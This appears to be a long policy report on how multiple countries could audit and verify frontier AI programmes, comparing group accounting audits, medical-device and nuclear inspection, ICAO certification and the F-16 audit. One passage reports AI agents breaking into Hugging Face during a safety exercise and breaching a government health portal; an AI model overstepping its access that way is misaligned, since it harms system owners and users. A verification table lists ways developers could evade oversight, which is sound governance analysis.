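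Public and private auditors each have drawbacks when an audit has to satisfy several countries. A public institute may know classified details about weapons that a private firm does not, but it answers to one government, and others may suspect it of protecting a domestic company. Other countries may accept a private auditor more readily, but it may lack the clearance to run the most dangerous tests. A private lead auditor could therefore examine security, management and ordinary tests, while a public AI institute runs the dangerous ones and reports the results to the lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues allow for this by including government bodies among possible subcontractors. The final report would have to say which conclusions came from the institute, so that a sceptical country could discount them.

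### How accountants audit a multinational company

Accountants already carry out single audits of organisations that operate in many countries. When a parent company publishes accounts for itself and its subsidiaries, a group auditor gives one opinion on all of them together. Component auditors, who audit the subsidiaries and other parts, do much of the local work. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the auditing rules that many countries use. Its standard for group audits, *ISA 600 (Revised), Special Considerations* (2022), applies to accounting periods that began on or after 15 December 2023.

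The group auditor first identifies where the accounts are most likely to contain an error large enough to mislead readers. It then decides which parts of the group to examine and what the component auditors should do. According to the IAASB's *ISA 600 Group Audits Factsheet*, the group auditor directs and supervises the component auditors, reviews their work and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. It then signs a single opinion, so readers of the accounts don't need to decide which of a dozen local firms to believe. The group auditor is responsible for that opinion even if a component auditor made the mistake.

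The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's accounting regulator, explains in its *ISA (UK) 600 Exposure Draft* that the group auditor cannot simply collect reports, because a component auditor may miss an error and the group auditor may then fail to notice. The FRC therefore requires the group auditor to take a sufficient part in the work and stresses two-way communication. The revised standard also treats component auditors as members of the audit team, according to *Reminders on group audit* from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales. The IAASB's chair said regulators had identified group audits as an area of concern, as quoted in Accounting Today's *IAASB releases revised standard for group audits*.

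A lead auditor for AI could work in much the same way, with local auditors who know the law and language of each host country. But a parent company can normally order a subsidiary to give auditors its records. A frontier developer that only rents its data centre and hires its testers has to arrange the auditors' access by contract. Accountants also have detailed, widely shared rules on what accounts should contain, whereas Brundage and colleagues find no accepted criteria of comparable detail for frontier AI.

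Group audits also fail. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Wirecard also shows the risk in evidence held abroad. In 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, probably did not exist, although its auditor had approved its financial statements for years. The lead auditor of an AI programme should therefore get the computer usage records in country B directly from the data centre company, rather than accept the developer's copy.

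### How five medical-device regulators share an audit

Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States share audits through the Medical Device Single Audit Program, which they piloted from 2014 to 2016. A manufacturer chooses and pays a private auditing organisation that the regulators have approved. The auditors examine how the manufacturer designs and makes its devices, handles complaints and corrects faults. They apply the international standard ISO 13485 and the rules of each participating country where the manufacturer sells. They carry out a full audit every three years and smaller ones in the years between.

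The regulators receive the same report but use it differently. Canada requires the audit before it licenses any device except those with the lowest risk. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the report in place of its own routine inspections but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. The others use it as evidence for their own decisions. No country has to approve a device because another has done so. The regulators also assess the auditing organisations and watch some of their audits. Auditors must report the most serious problems to the regulators within days.

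This is probably the best existing model for sharing an AI audit, because governments avoid repeating the work but still make their own decisions. However, the audit covers the manufacturer's management system and does not decide whether a new device is safe and effective. The closest equivalent in AI would be an audit of a developer's security, record-keeping and incident handling, and governments might still want their own institutes to test a model's most dangerous abilities. Stein and colleagues recommend a similar division. The timetable would also have to change, since a developer can release several models between annual visits.

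### What mutual recognition would need in AI

Under full mutual recognition, a country accepts an audit or certificate made under another country's rules. The medical regulators stop short of this. They agreed on the auditors and the method beforehand, and each still makes its own decisions. Governments would find the medical arrangement easier to accept for AI, but either arrangement needs at least four things.

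The first is a set of common criteria. Brundage and colleagues compared existing rules with their four kinds of risk. They found that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and security, and partly covers emotional dependence and similar harms. California's and New York's laws fully cover only security and do not cover emotional dependence and similar harms at all, so a European regulator could not accept an audit against those laws as complete. Governments could agree on a common core and have the same auditors check each country's additional rules, as the medical regulators do.

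Governments also need to agree on who may audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest tiered accreditation, with a basic qualification and specialist ones in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Without accreditation, calling an audit "independent" may mean very little. The White House accord that American developers signed in September 2026 calls for outside assessment but does not say who is qualified to do it or how to handle conflicts of interest, an omission Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but two developers could still satisfy the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

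A regulator relying on a foreign audit must also be able to see how the auditor reached its conclusion. A one-page certificate does not show which systems the auditors sampled, what the developer refused to hand over or which findings it disputed. Those details are in the working papers, the auditor's record of its evidence and reasoning. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to have access to information held by auditors as well as by developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that another auditor with the full report and the same access should be able to repeat the main steps. If the papers must stay in the home country for secrecy reasons, foreign regulators might at least read them there.

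Finally, each country has to keep the right to repeat or reject an audit. It might repeat a few randomly chosen tests, or all of them after a serious incident. Too many repeats would bring back the costs and leaks that the single audit was meant to avoid, so governments might agree to a small number each year and allow more if they have evidence of a problem. A country that rejects an audit should give its reasons, since the fault may affect everyone else who relied on the audit.

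### The invented programme with one lead auditor

Suppose the four countries in the invented programme jointly accredit a private lead auditor. The lead auditor is based in country A, near the developer, and directs local auditors in B and C. The developer's contracts with the data centre company and the testing contractor give the auditors a right of access.

| Audit question | How the lead auditor gets the evidence | What could still get in the way |
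|---|---|---|
| Did training follow the stated safety policy? | Reads the developer's logs in A; local auditors get usage records from the data centre in B | Confidentiality owed to the data centre's other customers |
| Who could copy the model weights? | Checks staff in A, administrators in B and the contractor's computers in C | A contract that omits one of these, or a law in B or C that overrides it |
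| Did the contractor run the tests before release as claimed? | Compares the published summary with the raw results in C | Missing or altered results |
| Did the developer tell affected countries of serious incidents? | Compares incident records in A, B and C with the notices sent | Authorities in D may not show a private auditor what they received |

The biggest improvement over the parallel audit is that one auditor can judge whether the protection of the weights works as a whole, because the contracts provide access to both the contractor's copy in C and the administrators' logs in B. The lead auditor can also compare the chip-hours in the developer's logs with those on the data centre's bill without waiting for two governments to exchange figures. If a difference remains unexplained, the lead auditor can send the local auditors back.

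However, if the contractor in C refuses to honour the clause, the lead auditor can record the refusal and withhold a favourable conclusion, but it can't compel access. The developer could sue or change contractors, though by then the copy of the weights might be gone.

The four governments would then decide separately what to do. A's regulator might order the developer to fix a weakness. B's audit office might accept the findings on the building's security but check for itself how the company spent the subsidy. C's AI institute might repeat one of the contractor's tests. D's regulator might accept everything except the tests of harmful answers, which it could rerun in its own language.

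### Dependence on someone else's auditor

Countries B, C and D would still depend on an auditor that the developer selected or its home government approved. Either could favour a lenient one. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger. Brundage and colleagues report that the American aviation regulator had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts, and that 39% of the employees meant to represent the regulator felt undue pressure from management. Two crashes, both outside the United States, killed 346 people. Other countries had relied heavily on the American approval when they let the aircraft fly.

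One remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Brundage and colleagues cite a rare experiment on this by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), who studied environmental audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The four countries could do the same by drawing the lead auditor from an accredited list and paying it from a levy. Rechecking the work would be much harder, though, because a second team cannot repeat months of interviews and log analysis as easily as it can measure smoke from a chimney.

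Random selection would not remove the home government's influence. Country A could deny clearances to foreign auditors or forbid the lead auditor to send its papers abroad. An oversight board with members from several countries could set the standards and publicise such interference, but it couldn't overrule A's law. The American government's brief request that developers stop sharing unreleased models with Britain shows that even close allies can't count on access.

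The other safeguard is the right to reject the audit. After the second 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Both had relied on the American approval but could still withdraw their own. This right is worth more to countries with large markets. A developer would take great care to keep the European Union's approval, but might stop serving a small country that demanded a second audit.

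These replies are convincing for countries that trust one another's courts and have enough customers that developers want to satisfy them. Such countries would get a deeper audit than most could carry out alone, and could repeat parts of it when in doubt. The replies are much weaker for the United States and China, since neither is likely to accept an auditor that the other has vetted. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for agreements between such rivals, and it already calls for several independently selected teams. Each government would probably insist on choosing some of the inspectors itself.

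## A joint team or an international inspection body

The third proposal puts auditors from several countries into one body, which examines the whole programme and answers to all the participating governments. The body might exist for a single audit, like the joint teams that national audit offices occasionally form, or be a permanent organisation with its own inspectors.

### Why countries might want a shared body

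Auditors who stay in their own countries have legal powers but see only part of the programme. A private lead auditor sees more but relies on contracts, which a company can break. An international body could have both the wider view and the legal power to enter sites. If countries A, B and C in the invented programme signed a treaty admitting its inspectors, they could read the training logs in A, compare them with the usage records in B and look for the contractor's copy of the weights in C. They would also report to the government of D, which has only users in its territory and would otherwise depend on what the other governments chose to tell it.

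Rival countries have the most to gain from inspecting jointly. If an American institute reported that an American developer protected its model weights well, Chinese officials would have little reason to believe it, and American officials would treat a Chinese institute's report the same way. Yet each country has good reason to care what happens in the other's laboratories, because an AI agent that escapes from a test can do damage anywhere. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An Australian auditor, however, has no power to demand OpenAI's records in California.

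This argument holds only if states that distrust one another's auditors will trust a body they run together. Many states have trusted such a body to inspect nuclear material, but under conditions that are mostly absent in AI development.

### Three possible designs

The quickest design to set up is a joint team that governments appoint for one audit. It needs an agreement between the countries concerned, and perhaps with the developer, but no new organisation. Its members have no legal powers, so at each site they depend on the host country's law and goodwill. In early 2021, for example, 17 international and 17 Chinese experts studied the origins of Covid-19 in China and wrote a joint report. The head of the World Health Organization, which had convened the study, said afterwards that the international members had struggled to get raw data, and 14 governments complained about the team's access.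 AI auditors would examine continuing work rather than a past event, and a developer might want their approval to sell abroad. Without such an incentive, a joint AI team would probably have the same trouble.

A permanent inspectorate would send its own staff to developers and data centres under a treaty. Inspectors who had visited many programmes would know what normal records look like and could spot unusual ones. They could also return when a model changed, after a temporary team would have disbanded. However, the inspectorate would have to recruit from the few hundred people who test frontier AI full-time, and the treaty would have to settle what happens when a country refuses entry.

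A certification body would inspect governments, checking whether each country has adequate rules for AI developers, a regulator with enough skilled staff, and regular inspections. This design is the least intrusive, because developers' secrets stay with their national regulators, but it also reveals the least about any one programme. Country D would learn that Country A has a competent regulator, but would still have to take that regulator's word on who could copy the weights.

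### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes the certification design in the most detail. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, rather than companies or AI projects, for meeting minimum standards of oversight.

The organisation would have no police, so its members would enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to sell that country specialised hardware such as AI chips. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al.) adds that the organisation could make both bans a condition of certification. A country that kept trading freely with uncertified countries would then lose its own certificate, and a country that stayed outside would lose export customers and access to chips.

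One of their models is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency through which countries agree on standards for air travel. Each country licenses its own airlines, pilots and aircraft, and since 1999 ICAO has audited how well countries do this. Its auditors check eight elements of a country's system, including its aviation law, the qualifications of the regulator's staff, its licensing, its routine inspections and how it deals with faults. If they find that a regulator is letting dangerous operators fly, ICAO publishes a "significant safety concern".

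ICAO can't ground an airline, but other countries can act on its warnings. In 2015 it published a concern about Thailand, whose regulator had not properly checked the airlines it licensed. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which kept Thai airlines from opening routes there. Thailand created a new regulator and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017.

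Applying this to AI would be harder. Airport officials can tell which country licensed an arriving aircraft, but customs officers can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design an imported pump. The largest countries are also harder to exclude than Thailand. The United States has relied mainly on voluntary agreements for testing before release, so a strict certifier might have to fail it, but few countries could do without American software.

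A good rating for a national system can also hide a bad audit. ICAO had rated American oversight well above the world average before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which excessive delegation to the manufacturer played a part. A certifier for AI would therefore need to check a sample of the regulator's actual cases, which would require access to some of the developers' secrets after all. The proposal covers only civilian AI, as its title indicates. But a developer may sell the same model to hospitals and armed forces, and the organisation would have to decide which rules apply to weights used by both.

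### How nuclear inspectors divide their work

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has compared the institution he wants for AI to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member without nuclear weapons must declare its nuclear material and admit the agency's inspectors.

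In the European Union, the IAEA shares this work with Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors work for the European Commission. Plant operators send their accounts to the Commission, which checks them and passes them on to the IAEA. Both inspectorates visit the plants. Since 1992 they have planned visits together, shared cameras, seals and laboratory work, and tried not to send two inspectors where one is enough. The IAEA still draws its own conclusions, because countries outside Europe would have little faith in a system in which only Europeans inspected European plants.

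Euratom has more power over companies than the IAEA, which deals with governments. If an operator refuses entry, the Commission can seek a court order, and for a serious breach it can take nuclear material away from the company. The IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council for breaking its agreement, but the agency cannot force entry, and North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002.

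AI inspectors could divide their work in a similar way. A regional inspectorate, probably European at first, would have legal power over companies and make most of the visits. A global body would repeat some of its measurements and decide whether to trust its results. This could work well among countries that already share laws and a court, but the United States and China share neither.

Nuclear material also suits inspectors unusually well. They can weigh it, identify it by its radiation and seal it in a container. They can then apply a simple equation:

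material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of nuclear material, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, inspectors expect to find 550 kg. If they find 540 kg, the operator has to explain the missing 10 kg, which might be a measurement error or residue in the pipes. The IAEA also uses fixed thresholds. It assumes that someone with about 8 kg of plutonium, or with highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, might be able to make a bomb.

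An AI inspector could keep a similar account of computing. A data centre with 50,000 chips can supply at most 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the inspector could ask how customers used them. But missing plutonium still exists somewhere, while a used chip-hour leaves only records, which a developer could falsify. The amount of computing needed to make a dangerous model also keeps falling, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less. Seals are much less useful on servers than on drums of uranium, since a thief can copy a model's weights over a network and leave the original in place.

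Even with these advantages, nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, run partly at a site they had been visiting, because they checked only the material that Iraq declared. They learned of it after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA later obtained wider rights to look for undeclared activity in countries that agree to them. AI inspectors would need similar rights from the start, since a developer could train a model in a data centre it had not declared. The United States and China might well refuse. As recognised nuclear powers, they choose which civilian sites to open to the IAEA, so neither has accepted for itself the regime that Støre has in mind.

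### What rivals could check about AI training

Verification means confirming another party's claims about what it has done. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, examines how to do this without exposing the model. It concludes that researchers cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings. It describes computing power as more promising to verify, because frontier training needs an enormous amount of it in large data centres that are hard to hide, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

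That concentration may not last. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the American chips it is still allowed to buy because it is building its own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China was probably many years behind. If China caught up, a system that relied on TSMC's records would miss more chips every year.

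A chip's location is among the simpler facts to check. Inspectors can trace chips through sales and shipping records and count them on site. They can also send a signal to a chip and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated location software that uses such delays.

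The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system for checking the computing used. A developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the data centre company checks that notice before supplying the computers. In the invented programme, the company in B would refuse to start until it had seen the notice from A, and inspectors could later compare the notice with the bill. If the inspectors did not trust the company either, they could fit tamper-detecting meters to measure the chips' power use and the traffic between them. The meters would show when the chips were working hard together, as they do in training, but not what they were computing.

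Inspectors also need to know that the model they tested is the one in use. They could take a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if even one weight changes. Confidential computing, a security feature of recent chips, would let them take the fingerprint without seeing the weights. The developer supplies the model, the inspectors supply their test questions, and both sides review the program that will run the test. The chip keeps each side's material hidden from the other and releases only the result, which could include the fingerprint.

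The training data is harder to verify. In Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud's *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), which the board cites, a developer hands over copies of a model saved at different points in training, along with the training data in the order it claims to have used. A model tends to perform slightly better on examples it was just trained on than on those it has not yet reached. A verifier can look for that pattern in each saved copy, and if it is missing, the developer may have lied about the data. In the paper's experiments, this and related checks caught a wide range of known ways to cheat. But the verifier needs the weights and data, which a developer is unlikely to send to a rival country.

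| Fact to check | Method | How far it has got | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Shipping records, site visits, timed signals | In use or demonstrated | Smuggle chips, or rent computing in a country outside the system |
| Computing used in training | Data centre's records | Available now | Collude with the data centre company |
| Computing used in training | Tamper-detecting meters | Proposed for use between states | Disguise training as other work |
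| Identity and test results of a model | Fingerprint and tests in confidential computing | Possible on recent chips | Break the chip's protection with a state's help |
| Training data | Checks on saved copies | Demonstrated on small models | Train a second, undeclared model |
| Most properties of a computation | Verification built into future chips | Proposed | Tamper with the chips before installation |

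The most optimistic estimate the board received was that the last method would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic experts thought it impossible. Even a successful design would take a few years to reach enough of the world's chips. The board also suggests neutral data centres, which rival states would build and guard together for the most sensitive work. These centres might be the best place for the checks on training data, but the states would first have to agree on who supplies the chips.

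Researchers suggest combining several verification methods because someone could get around any one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches, including security features in chips, separate devices attached to them, and programmes for whistleblowers. If a state falsified its hardware readings, for example, its engineers could still report it. Methods that work between a company and a friendly auditor are currently much more developed than methods that would withstand an attack by a government.

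### The leaders' call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, an initiative by Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates.

The leaders want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

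As the Hindustan Times points out, the call is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. It also does not choose among the three designs, since an institution could "enable verification" by inspecting developers, by certifying their governments or merely by publishing methods for others to use.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by the following day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leading American and Chinese developers are therefore based outside the signatory countries. The signatories have customers, some data centres and, in the European Union's case, a law on AI. Without American or Chinese agreement, they could require independent evaluation as a condition of selling in their markets, but they could not send inspectors to California.

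UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call on the day it was launched. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that he also welcomed a brief from the UN's new scientific panel on the risk of losing control of AI, and encouraged experts from AI companies and institutes to work with the panel. Stanciuc also reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Such an agreement might bring in governments that did not sign the call. In November, however, Donald Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

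### The American-Chinese dialogue

The United States and China have begun a separate and much more modest process. In September 2026, Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, chaired a first discussion of AI, held in the United States. The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The quoted passages don't mention audits or inspections.

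In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from Russian state media. This exchange would cover only methods, but it could still be valuable because neither country can judge the other's test results without knowing how the tests were done.

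Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the incident channel could work, both governments would need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. He thought the channel would need technical staff, and that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. If the channel worked, it could help an auditor answer the fourth question in the invented programme, since an agreed threshold would establish when a country was entitled to a warning.

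Chinese commentators want similar details settled. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November talks could cover a shared definition of major risks and deadlines for reporting incidents. It also wanted consequences for failing to report them.

The dialogue had not resumed by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) described the next round as due that month. The governments had set it for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. An auditor could not check compliance without a written text to use as a standard.

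Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne. This makes it harder to imagine the two countries counting each other's chips. If an inventory reassured Washington about China's training runs, Washington would also learn from it which smuggling routes to close and how well its export controls were working. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reports.

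### Delay, vetoes and spies

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather the European Union and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against hacking, and held executives and companies liable, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*.

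The international institutions proposed as models for AI inspection took years to develop. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and it was created three and a half years later, in July 1957. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) began compulsory audits 55 years after countries signed its founding convention. Frontier AI developers now release several models a year. But governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, and a few countries could send a joint team to one willing developer within months, without waiting for a finished institution. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly recommends starting with self-reporting and records that are hard to falsify, since the hardware methods will take longer.

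A Security Council veto is harder to overcome. None of the Council's five permanent members signed the September call, and any one of them could block a resolution to punish a country for refusing inspectors. Governments could instead create the body by a separate treaty and let its board decide by majority, as the IAEA's board can. They could also enforce its findings through their own trade laws, as Trager and colleagues propose, which would not require the Council's approval. Neither arrangement would give inspectors access to a country that had not joined. If the United States and China stayed out, the body could still check part of an American or Chinese programme by inspecting data centres and contractors in its member countries.

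Inspectors might spy for their home governments. In January 1999, American officials told the New York Times that American spies had worked under cover on UN weapons inspection teams in Iraq. An international inspectorate would also hold many developers' secrets in one place, where an outsider could try to steal them. The board warns that even the location or capacity of a data centre could reveal other strategic information.

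The usual reply is to design inspections so that inspectors learn as little as possible. Host countries could reject individual inspectors, as they can at the IAEA, and with confidential computing the inspectorate would not need to hold any model weights. Rivals have also accepted inspectors at the gate of a secret site. Under the 1987 treaty that banned medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, and Soviet and later Russian inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They could check any vehicle leaving the factory that was large enough to carry a banned missile, but could not move freely inside.

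Electricity meters outside a data centre would monitor training in roughly the same way, because training uses a great deal of power for weeks. They would be much less useful for protecting the weights. The inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for something the size of a lorry, but an employee might carry a copied model out of the building on a drive in a pocket.

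## Who answers for a programme with no single owner

Each of the three proposals assumes that auditors can find out whom to ask. This may be difficult in a frontier AI programme, because one company can own the model, another the building and a third the computers, and none of them can give a full account. Governments had a similar problem when they built fighter aircraft together, and their audit offices recorded in detail how they coped.

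### How responsibility gets split

Suppose a property company owns the invented programme's data centre in country B, a cloud operator runs the computers, and the developer in country A rents them. A pension fund and B's government supplied some of the money. An auditor who wants to know who could copy the model weights might start with the developer, which knows which of its employees had access but not who maintained the machines. The cloud operator knows its own administrators, but its contract may forbid it to show a customer's records to outsiders. The property company has the door logs but doesn't know what ran on the chips. The investors have financial forecasts and perhaps some board papers. Each could truthfully refer the auditor to one of the others.

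The people who hold the records are often not the people who made the decisions. The developer decides when to train a model, but the cloud operator may decide when to install a security update, and B's government may have required a local maintenance firm as a condition of its subsidy. An auditor who found an unlocked administrator account would need to know which of them had chosen to leave it unlocked.

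Liability is split again. If a thief used that account to copy the weights, the developer might blame the operator's security, and the operator might reply that the developer had chosen the settings. Their contract may limit what each owes the other, but it probably doesn't specify who owes an explanation to country D, where hospitals use the model. The auditor doesn't have to decide who is liable, because courts do that, but people who expect a lawsuit have good reason to tell an auditor as little as possible.

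### A commercial programme: Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi. The partners announced in May 2025 that G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, would build it and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply the chips and Cisco the networking and security equipment. The Japanese investor SoftBank was also a partner. The cluster is part of a larger campus that the American and Emirati governments support. G42's owners include Microsoft and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

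The partners have not published their contracts, so the table's list of who holds the records is an inference from the roles they announced. An auditor would first have to check whether those roles had changed.

| Record | Likely holder | Where the holder might send the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Building access, electricity use | G42 | To the operators, for what ran on the chips |
| Computer usage logs, administrators' accounts | Oracle | To OpenAI, for the purpose of each job |
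| Training logs, safety decisions, access to weights | OpenAI | To Oracle, for who maintained the machines |
| Chip deliveries and serial numbers | Nvidia | To G42, for where the chips are now |
| Export licences and their conditions | US Commerce Department | To the companies, for whether they complied |
| Terms of investment | G42, SoftBank and other investors | To OpenAI or Oracle, for anything technical |

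Responsibility is hardest to assign between the two operators, Oracle and OpenAI. "Operate" could mean that Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI only sends them work, or that OpenAI's own engineers have administrator access. The arrangement determines which company could have copied the weights without the other noticing. OpenAI might also use the Abu Dhabi cluster mainly to serve customers and train its models elsewhere, in which case the training logs would come mostly from other sites.

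Each government also sees only part of the programme. The site is in the Emirates, whose government has an interest in the builder through Mubadala. American authorities have jurisdiction over the developer and the cloud operator, and they control the chip licences. One investor has its head office in Japan. A country whose citizens only use a model that runs in Abu Dhabi has none of these connections.

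### A public programme: OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM has even more participants: about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres. Charles University in Prague coordinates the consortium, which began work in February 2025 on openly available language models for European languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, of which €20.6 million comes from the European Union. The total is far too small for a frontier model, so the project is a useful comparison only for its structure.

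No one owns the whole of this programme either. As coordinator, Charles University should hold the grant agreement and the consortium's reports to the European Commission. Each partner keeps its own staff records and research files, while the usage logs stay at the supercomputing centres, including those in Finland, Italy and Spain.

But the auditors have a much easier starting point. The EU's standard grant terms require recipients to keep their records, usually for five years after the final payment, and to admit auditors from the Commission and the European Court of Auditors. Recipients must also ensure that these auditors can examine subcontractors, so a university cannot end an inquiry by saying that a subcontractor has the files.

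These rights come with the grant, so the auditors can check whether a partner employed the researchers it charged for and delivered what it promised. The grant gives them little basis for judging how well a laboratory protects its model weights. A private developer that takes no grant has not accepted these terms.

### The F-16 and the refused price data

In June 1975 Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway agreed to produce and buy the F-16 fighter with the United States. The first order was for 998 aircraft, 650 for the United States and 348 for the Europeans. European firms did part of the work. The US Department of Defense managed the programme under American rules, and if the governments disagreed over how to interpret them, the US Secretary of Defense could settle the matter.

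The national audit offices of all five countries held their first formal conference on the programme in 1979, on the initiative of the Danish and Norwegian offices, and then met every year. The F-16 SAI Conference's *Lessons Learned* (1997) summarises their experience (an SAI, or supreme audit institution, is a national audit office). The conference had no authority of its own and could not go beyond its members' powers. It agreed its joint papers by consensus, and each office could change the text before reporting at home.

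At first the European auditors did much of the work themselves. In 1979 and 1980 they reported on how the US Air Force managed the programme, administered its contracts and adjusted prices. They also examined the Brussels office that supervised the European contracts, having learned in 1977 that it was using resources for other purposes. The paper describes this office as run by Americans and paid for by Europeans. The auditors found that it could probably manage with fewer staff and that the European countries were paying for US Air Force visits there. The Air Force cut the office back. Later in the decade the Europeans came to rely on American auditors, who already understood the accounting systems and could work faster.

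Even after many years, the Europeans often didn't know which Air Force unit was responsible for what, because the Air Force kept reorganising. The last aircraft of the original order arrived in 1984. In 1995 the Inspector General of the US Department of Defense, its internal auditor, identified a key participant in closing the contracts whom nobody at the conference had known about.

Some questions had no good answer because the governments had never agreed how to measure the result. The United States had promised European industry work worth at least 58% of what the European governments spent on the first order. The official figure was 58.8%, but the auditors could not confirm it because the governments had set up no accounting procedure at the start. The four countries had also received about $65 million from sales of the aircraft to other countries, but the auditors did not know how that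 figure had been calculated. A dispute over how to share overheads lasted from 1977 until 1985, when the European offices concluded that it could not be solved. Partners in an AI programme could avoid similar disputes by defining terms such as "chip-hour" and "serious incident" before they sign.

Auditors had better access to price data at the beginning of the programme than at the end. Under an early technical agreement, the European audit offices and the defence ministries' contract auditors had unlimited access to cost and price data for the original order. They could see how an American contractor had arrived at its price, and European auditors took part in audits in the United States.

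In 1990 the European countries decided to upgrade their aircraft, and in 1993 the governments revised the technical agreement. The audit offices helped draft the new version and signed it. Under it, European auditors were to receive the Air Force's memoranda on its price negotiations, but it did not mention the audit offices' own right of access. The audit offices assumed they would work through the contract auditors.

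The United States had withdrawn from the production phase by then, but the Air Force still negotiated the contracts for the European governments. It refused to give the audit offices the negotiation memoranda because the contractor had classed them as proprietary, and American officials faced legal action if they released such information without a company's permission. In December 1994 the Air Force, the European governments and the contractor met without inviting the audit offices and agreed that the Air Force would write a summary of the negotiations instead. The summary left out contracts that were still under negotiation, and the auditors could not check it against the originals.

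In January 1996 the Norwegian audit office, acting for all four countries, asked the US General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office) to do the audit for them. The GAO agreed to examine four contracts, one chosen by each country. The Europeans wanted to choose from a full list, but the Air Force and the contractor did not intend to produce one, so the Europeans chose from a general survey.

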